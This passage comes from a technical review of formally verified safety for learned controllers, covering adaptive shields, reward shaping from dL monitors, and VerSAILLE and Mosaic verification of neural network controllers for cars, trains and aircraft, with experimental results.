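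As with justified speculative control, the model must be accurate, the system must start in a safe state, and a safe action must always be available. The proof assumes that every detected position is within a known distance ε of the true one, rather than exact, and that the number of objects has a known upper limit. The safety model allows for this error, but nobody has proved that the detector's error stays below ε, and no value of ε accounts for an obstacle that the detector misses entirely. The method also has no model monitor, so it would not detect errors in the equations.

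Hunt and colleagues tested the method in four simple simulated environments. Three of them used verified models that Mitsch co-authored, one for cruise control and one for robots avoiding obstacles. On its own, proximal policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm, had between 3,733 and 13,983 safety violations during training, depending on the environment. With the safety check added, it had none. Its reward was about the same in three environments and rose from 529 to 967 in cruise control.

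One environment is designed to reward unsafe behavior. A robot earns reward for cleaning up messes, and new messes appear when it hits an obstacle. A penalty for collisions might be too small to outweigh this incentive, but the safety check works regardless of the reward.

Detection was easy because objects of the same type always looked alike. Hunt and colleagues trained the detector on artificial scenes made from a single picture of each object and one background. The results show that the safety check can tolerate small position errors, but they give little indication of how often a detector on a real road would exceed its error limit. Hunt and colleagues name protection against deliberately misleading images as the next step.

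### A shield that loosens as measurements come in

Model update learning needs a finite list of models, but a quantity such as braking strength can take any value in a range. The adaptive shield of Feng and colleagues, including Platzer, handles such ranges with a single proof. The equations contain the unknown quantity itself, while the controller's tests use only bounds on it, which tighten as the system takes measurements.

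The train in the CESAR example needs 200 m to stop from 20 m/s if its brakes work at full strength. If only half the commanded braking is guaranteed, the shield must reserve 400 m. Once measurements show that the brakes deliver at least 80%, 250 m is enough, and the train may accelerate in places where the shield would previously have made it brake. The proof already covers every value of the bounds, so the train's computer only has to insert the current numbers.

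Noisy measurements can produce a wrong bound. Suppose the system estimates how much the slope of the track adds to the train's acceleration, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². For an upper bound with at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the system must add about 0.48 m/s² to a single measurement. If it averages 20 independent measurements from the same place, it needs to add only about 0.11 m/s² to the average. On a real track, the measurements come from different places and the slope may vary between them, so each measurement also needs a margin that grows with its distance from the train.

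Every new bound uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designer accepts. The learner can decide when to use the budget and how to weight each measurement, but it must decide before seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could keep the favorable measurements and discard the rest, and the stated probabilities would be wrong. For a similar reason, the shield doesn't reuse a measurement in later control cycles. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving but still apply.

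With a budget of ε, an entire run is safe with a probability of at least 1 − ε, however long it lasts. This guarantee holds if the system starts in a state that satisfies the loop invariant, the initial bounds are correct, the environment follows the equations for some permitted value of the unknowns, and the sensor noise has the specified distribution. If training consists of many runs with separate budgets, the risks add up. For 10,000 runs with a budget of 10⁻⁷ each, the probability that any run is unsafe is at most 0.1%.

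In the car-following example, an engineer could specify that p lies anywhere between 0.25 and 1, which would cover a true value of 0.3. The car would then have to be cautious at the start, because with p = 0.25 it would need 16 m to stop an approach at 4 m/s. If the gap were 16 m, the car would have to open it at once. The guarantee would still fail if the true p were 0.2.

Feng and colleagues compared learners with no shield, with a fixed shield and with an adaptive one in four simulated case studies. They ran one of these, a train on varied tracks, in two versions. Neither shield allowed any crashes, so the table lists crashes only for the unshielded learner:

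| Case study | Crashes in training, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train going up and down one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on regular tracks, noisy sensor | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
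| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

There were no crashes, as the theorem predicts for simulations that meet its assumptions. The rewards are more informative because they show that the adaptive shield recovers most of the reward lost with a fixed one. With a fixed shield, the robot can't cross the river because it never learns where the bridge is. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. In the aircraft study, the learner tries to infer whether the other plane is also acting to avoid a collision, in which case a gentler maneuver is enough.

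The shield added at most 15% to the running time during training. The larger burden is the expert's work in writing the model and proving it safe. The case studies required 32 proofs, of which KeYmaera X completed 27 automatically or with trivial help. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can complete each of the other five in under an hour.

### Shields that need less prior knowledge

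Several papers from 2026 try to reduce this reliance on experts. Cao, Wu and colleagues object in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) that the adaptive shield requires an expert's model of the dynamics and a verified fallback. They start from a barrier certificate, a function that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and whose expected value never rises as the system runs. If the function starts at 0.05, the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most 5%.

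When a program learns such a function from data, nobody has proved that its expected value never rises, so Cao and colleagues test this at runtime. A score starts at 1, grows when the function's value rises and shrinks when it falls. If the alarm is set to go off at a score of 20, the chance of a false alarm in any one run is at most 5%. The test serves a similar purpose to a model monitor but doesn't need equations. However, it doesn't guarantee that an alarm will come before the system becomes unsafe.

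Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that there are finitely many states and that the possible transitions are known, but their probabilities are not. Their system estimates a range for each probability and recomputes the shield as the ranges narrow. If the estimated probability that an action leads to an accident is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action, and the learner may never collect the data needed to show that it is acceptable. An optimistic shield allows the action, at the risk of exceeding the limit. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cautious shield that keeps the true system within its risk limit, at a stated level of confidence, during and after training.

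Shields that tolerate some risk also have a problem that more data can't fix. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no such shield can both guarantee the risk limit and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each room offers an action that is certain to cause an accident, and the risk limit is 50%. A robot that would take the dangerous action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but one that would take it in both exceeds it. The shield has information only about the room the robot has entered, so it can't distinguish between these robots. The adaptive shield of Feng and colleagues avoids this problem because it blocks every action that is risky according to its model. Its budget covers only the chance that the inferred bounds are wrong.

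## Proving the trained network itself safe

A shield has to check every action while the machine runs. Those checks would be unnecessary if engineers could prove in advance that the trained network never chooses an action the shield would reject.

In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch (2024) argues that safety depends on how the environment responds, so it is not a property of the network alone. In the toy car with T = 0.5 s, for example, a velocity of −15 m/s is safe at 10 m from the line but not at 5 m. Open-loop verifiers, which analyze only a network's inputs and outputs, can handle large networks but ignore this response. Closed-loop verifiers analyze the network and its environment together, but their approximation errors grow over time. According to Mitsch, their guarantees last at most seconds in practice, which is of little use for a flight of several hours.

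He also criticizes the separation between verification and development, which makes it hard for either to benefit from the other.

### A cycle of proof and training

Mitsch proposes a cycle in which each proof attempt helps to train the next version of the network:

1. An engineer writes a partial specification. It lists either situations without the right actions, or actions without the conditions that make them safe.
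2. Software fills the gaps. CESAR can compute when an action is safe, and Fanoos, a tool by David Bayani and Mitsch, can describe what an existing network does in a given situation.
3. KeYmaera X tries to prove the completed specification safe. If the proof fails, the counterexamples can guide retraining.
4. ModelPlex derives a monitor from the proved specification.
5. The monitor supplies part of the reward for training.
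6. An open-loop verifier checks whether the trained network always satisfies the monitor. Wherever it doesn't, engineers can retrain the network or shield it.

Tools exist for the individual steps, but the paper is a sketch and reports no experiment with the whole cycle. The first of the four open problems Mitsch lists is to extract a control envelope from a trained network and prove it safe. The second is to detect when safety margins in operation differ from those in simulation, which may mean the simulation was unrealistic.

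The third problem concerns the critic, the part of some learning algorithms that predicts how well an action will turn out. When the critic and the envelope disagree about an action, it is hard to tell whether the critic is too optimistic or the envelope is too cautious. The last problem is how to turn proofs that a system reaches its goal into rewards. A learner could, for instance, earn a reward for doing better than the strategy in the proof.

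### Turning the monitor into a reward

Step 5 comes from *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Qian and Mitsch, 2023), which replaces the controller monitor's yes or no with a margin. For the toy car, the condition p + Tv > 0 has the margin p + Tv. At p = 10 m, the margin is 2.5 m for a velocity of −15 m/s and −2.5 m for −25 m/s. The learner gets this feedback on the choice itself, so it can find out that an action was unsafe without crashing.

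If a monitor requires several conditions at once, its margin is the smallest of their margins. The toy car's monitor also requires p⁺ = p, and an equality that holds has a margin of zero, so every permitted velocity would get a margin of zero. Qian and Mitsch therefore ignore equalities that hold.

In the basic version, the reward includes the margin only when it is negative. Positive margins are largest far from the limit, so rewarding them could make the learner overcautious. Designers can also rescale the margins, for example to make speeding count more than unusually strong braking, as long as the sign stays the same. Cubing enlarges a violation of −2 to −8 but shrinks one of −0.5 to −0.125, so one of the paper's scaling functions takes the cube root of small violations instead.

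Qian and Mitsch tested their rewards on a simulated road where the speed limit changes from 50 to 80, then to 40 and back to 50 km/h. The standard reward penalizes slow driving, energy use, jerky acceleration and speeding. Qian and Mitsch replaced the speeding penalty with margins from a train-control model. Training settled after about 1,250 epochs with the basic version of their reward, compared with 3,000 for the standard reward, although the two used different learning rates. Some of the controllers trained with the new rewards stayed below the limit throughout and left a larger gap to it than the standard controller. Others violated the safety condition where the next limit was lower than the current one.

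A second setup used a deliberately unusual monitor, which required the car to meet each speed limit only by the end of the stretch of road where it applied. Two of the three reward versions produced controllers that satisfied the monitor. The third put more weight on speed, and its controller violated the monitor on entering the 40 km/h stretch.

These failures are unsurprising, because a reward can discourage an action but can't rule it out. If a moment of speeding loses one point but avoids three points in penalties for slow driving, the best policy is to speed. A higher penalty for speeding would change that, but the learner still learns only from the states it visits. One of the tested versions adds the change in the margin from one step to the next. In theory, this leaves the best policy unchanged, which avoids unwanted side effects but also means it can't fix a reward whose best policy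 is unsafe. Qian and Mitsch suggest adding a shield.

### From single decisions to unlimited time

A safety guarantee must cover states the learner never visited. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) provide such a guarantee in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* with a method called VerSAILLE. The method starts from a finished dL proof, along with its loop invariant and the controller monitor derived from it. A network verifier then searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but where the network's action fails the monitor. If no such state exists, the network is safe for an unlimited time.

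As with a shielded learner, the reason is that every action that passes the monitor preserves the invariant. The verifier therefore only has to check single decisions and never has to calculate how the car moves. Teuber and colleagues formalize this by representing the network as a dL program that behaves identically, and show that `init → [(network; plant)*] safe` is valid.

For the toy car with T = 0.5 s, the verifier has to show that p + 0.5v > 0 whenever p > 0. A network that always outputs v = −p passes, because p + 0.5v is then 0.5p, which is positive. A network that always outputs −5 m/s fails wherever p is 2.5 m or less. From 2 m, it could carry the car half a metre past the line before the next decision. A ten-second test drive of this network from 100 m would end at 50 m, so it would not reveal the failure.

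The theorem still assumes an accurate model, so Mitsch's framework keeps monitors running during operation. If the verifier searches only the range of values the network was trained on, the theorem covers only runs that stay within that range.

It also assumes exact arithmetic. With the network that chooses v = −p, a car can halve its distance to the line every half second, so a car that starts 10 m away may be only a hundredth of a millimetre away after ten seconds. With exact arithmetic it never reaches the line, but a tiny sensor or rounding error could put it over. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses this by treating control as a game against an opponent who disturbs the sensing, the computation and the execution of commands.

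### Checking curved conditions with Mosaic

Standard network verifiers can check the toy car's condition because it is linear. More realistic monitors contain squared speeds, since stopping distance grows with the square of speed, and they combine many conditions with "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues developed Mosaic to handle such monitors. It works for piecewise linear networks, which divide their inputs into regions and compute a single linear function in each.

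Mosaic first adds straight-line approximations to each curved condition, some slightly too strict and some slightly too generous. It uses them to divide the inputs into tiles that do not overlap, and a standard verifier searches each tile for violations. Some of the violations it finds are false alarms caused by the approximation. To remove these, Mosaic replaces the network with its linear function in the region around each reported violation and gives the original curved condition to an exact solver. The solver's problem stays small because it involves only the network's few inputs, however many units the network has.

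Within the chosen range of values, Mosaic reports a violation exactly when one exists. It also avoids duplicate work. For one of the collision-avoidance cases below, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, while a naive rewriting of the conditions could have produced up to 39 trillion.

### Errors that testing missed

Teuber and colleagues first checked a cruise-control network with 256 units. It chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes in simulation. They retrained it in two rounds, starting about 13% of the runs in the unsafe regions. The new network was safe except at very small gaps, where an emergency-braking controller can take over. Checking it took about two minutes. On a tiny fraction of the same states, the best of four closed-loop tools took 12 minutes to prove safety for a tenth of a second, and the other three reached no result.

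Another network steered an airship around obstacles in gusty wind and completed 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash. Teuber and colleagues expected it to be safe, or almost safe, but the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the state space. These actions lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which are extremely rare when the simulator picks gusts at random.

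The largest networks in the study have 270 units each. They imitate a collision-avoidance system for aircraft and advise the pilot to climb, to descend or to refrain from one of these. The goal is to avoid near collisions, in which two planes come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Earlier researchers had already proved a control envelope for this problem in dL, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse it. They checked all situations within its invariant in which the other plane flies level, is at most 8,000 feet higher or lower, and is 6 to 40 seconds away. The result depends on the advisory that the pilot received before:

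| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
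| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one unsafe case, the network advises a descent after the pilot has been told to climb, leading to a near collision six seconds later. The number of regions is a poor measure of how often a network is wrong, since regions can differ greatly in size.

The two "safe" results cover less than they appear to. Like earlier researchers, Teuber and colleagues left out the advisory "clear of conflict", so the proof doesn't cover cases where the network wrongly gives the all-clear. When they examined planes that climb or descend, they found near collisions after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend", even with a partial search.

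### Limits on network size

In the worst case, each additional unit doubles the time Mosaic needs. Teuber and colleagues report that earlier work with unlimited-time guarantees had not exceeded 30 units in similar settings, so 270 units was a large step. Some verifiers handle networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but they check only small changes around individual inputs, whereas a safety proof has to cover every state in the invariant.

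Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, avoid the problem by using a Boolean circuit as the controller. The circuit learns much as a neural network does, but it divides the state space into finitely many cells and takes one fixed action in each. A program calculates which states the system may reach. If any are unsafe, it looks for a different action, and if none helps, it goes back one step at a time until it finds an earlier change that avoids the danger. The program then changes only the cells concerned, whereas retraining changes the whole controller and may introduce new errors. Kresse and colleagues repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks, including cruise control. The safety guarantee holds indefinitely only if the set of reachable states stops growing. Otherwise it covers a fixed number of steps.

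Other recent work improves the verifiers. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into easier parts, to closed-loop verification with nonlinear motion. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark in which a learned safety condition must continue to hold as the system runs, from every state in a bounded space. Such a condition could replace a loop invariant written by an expert. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) aims to let general-purpose theorem provers handle proofs that cover unlimited time for systems with neural networks.

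### When the simulator and the model disagree

The toy car comes from a study of highway driving, in which Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE, justified speculative control (JSC) and VeriPhy's fallback method to the same network. The task was a published case study with a written specification and a simulator. One car follows another in a single lane, and the network controls whether the following car brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates.

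The dL model allows for the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as possible and the following car's brakes deliver only their guaranteed minimum. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s, the car ahead can brake at 5 m/s², and the follower's guaranteed minimum is 4 m/s². The car ahead needs 40 m to stop and the follower needs 50 m, so the gap between them must be more than 10 m. Prebet and colleagues proved the model safe in KeYmaera X for trips of any length.

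The simulator, however, did not follow the specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's default setting it only lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. After a "brake" command, a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate to 15 m/s. The proof therefore didn't apply to the networks supplied with the case study, so Prebet and colleagues trained a new network whose commands set the acceleration directly.

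The verifier found 14,917 regions with unsafe choices in this network. Prebet and colleagues then started simulations from these examples and recorded 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. Braking in time would have prevented all the crashes in ordinary traffic. These counts are not crash rates, because the simulations were deliberately started where the network chose wrongly.

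Prebet and colleagues trace the errors to the training environment, where cars ahead rarely braked hard, the learner's brakes always worked at full strength, and training runs seem to have started from only a small part of the possible situations.

They also tested whether a shield could make this network safe. The simulator deviated from the model so much that JSC's model monitor would have switched the shield off in most states. They therefore loosened this monitor to check only whether the current state satisfies the invariant. They also had to widen the permitted range of speeds, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside it. In 1,000 runs that started inside the invariant and in which the car ahead braked hard, the results were:

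| Controller | Runs with a crash | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| network alone | 99.6% | 5.44 |
| with VeriPhy's fallback method | 0% | 16.47 |
| with JSC | 0% | 16.47 |

The 99.6% figure is a true crash rate, but it comes from an extreme test in which the car ahead always brakes hard. The crash rates of zero are strong evidence that shields help even when the simulator departs from the model. The safety theorem doesn't guarantee those results, because it requires an accurate model. The fallback version was also a Python program and lacked VeriPhy's proofs about machine code.

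For a second network, Prebet and colleagues made emergency stops more common in training and started 80% of the runs inside the invariant. They also shrank the network to two layers of 16 units to make verification easier. The network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car ahead, but the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations based on the verifier's examples produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. The higher counts don't show that the second network was worse, because this check covered up to five cars instead of two and assumed different brakes.

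In 221 of these simulations, the car would have crashed even if it had braked, which the proof rules out. This happened because the simulator calculates motion in small time steps. With finer steps, the crashes under braking disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

Prebet and colleagues conclude that the current simulator is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. They treated the model as correct and the simulator as wrong because the written specification supported the model. They acknowledge that other projects may not have such a specification.
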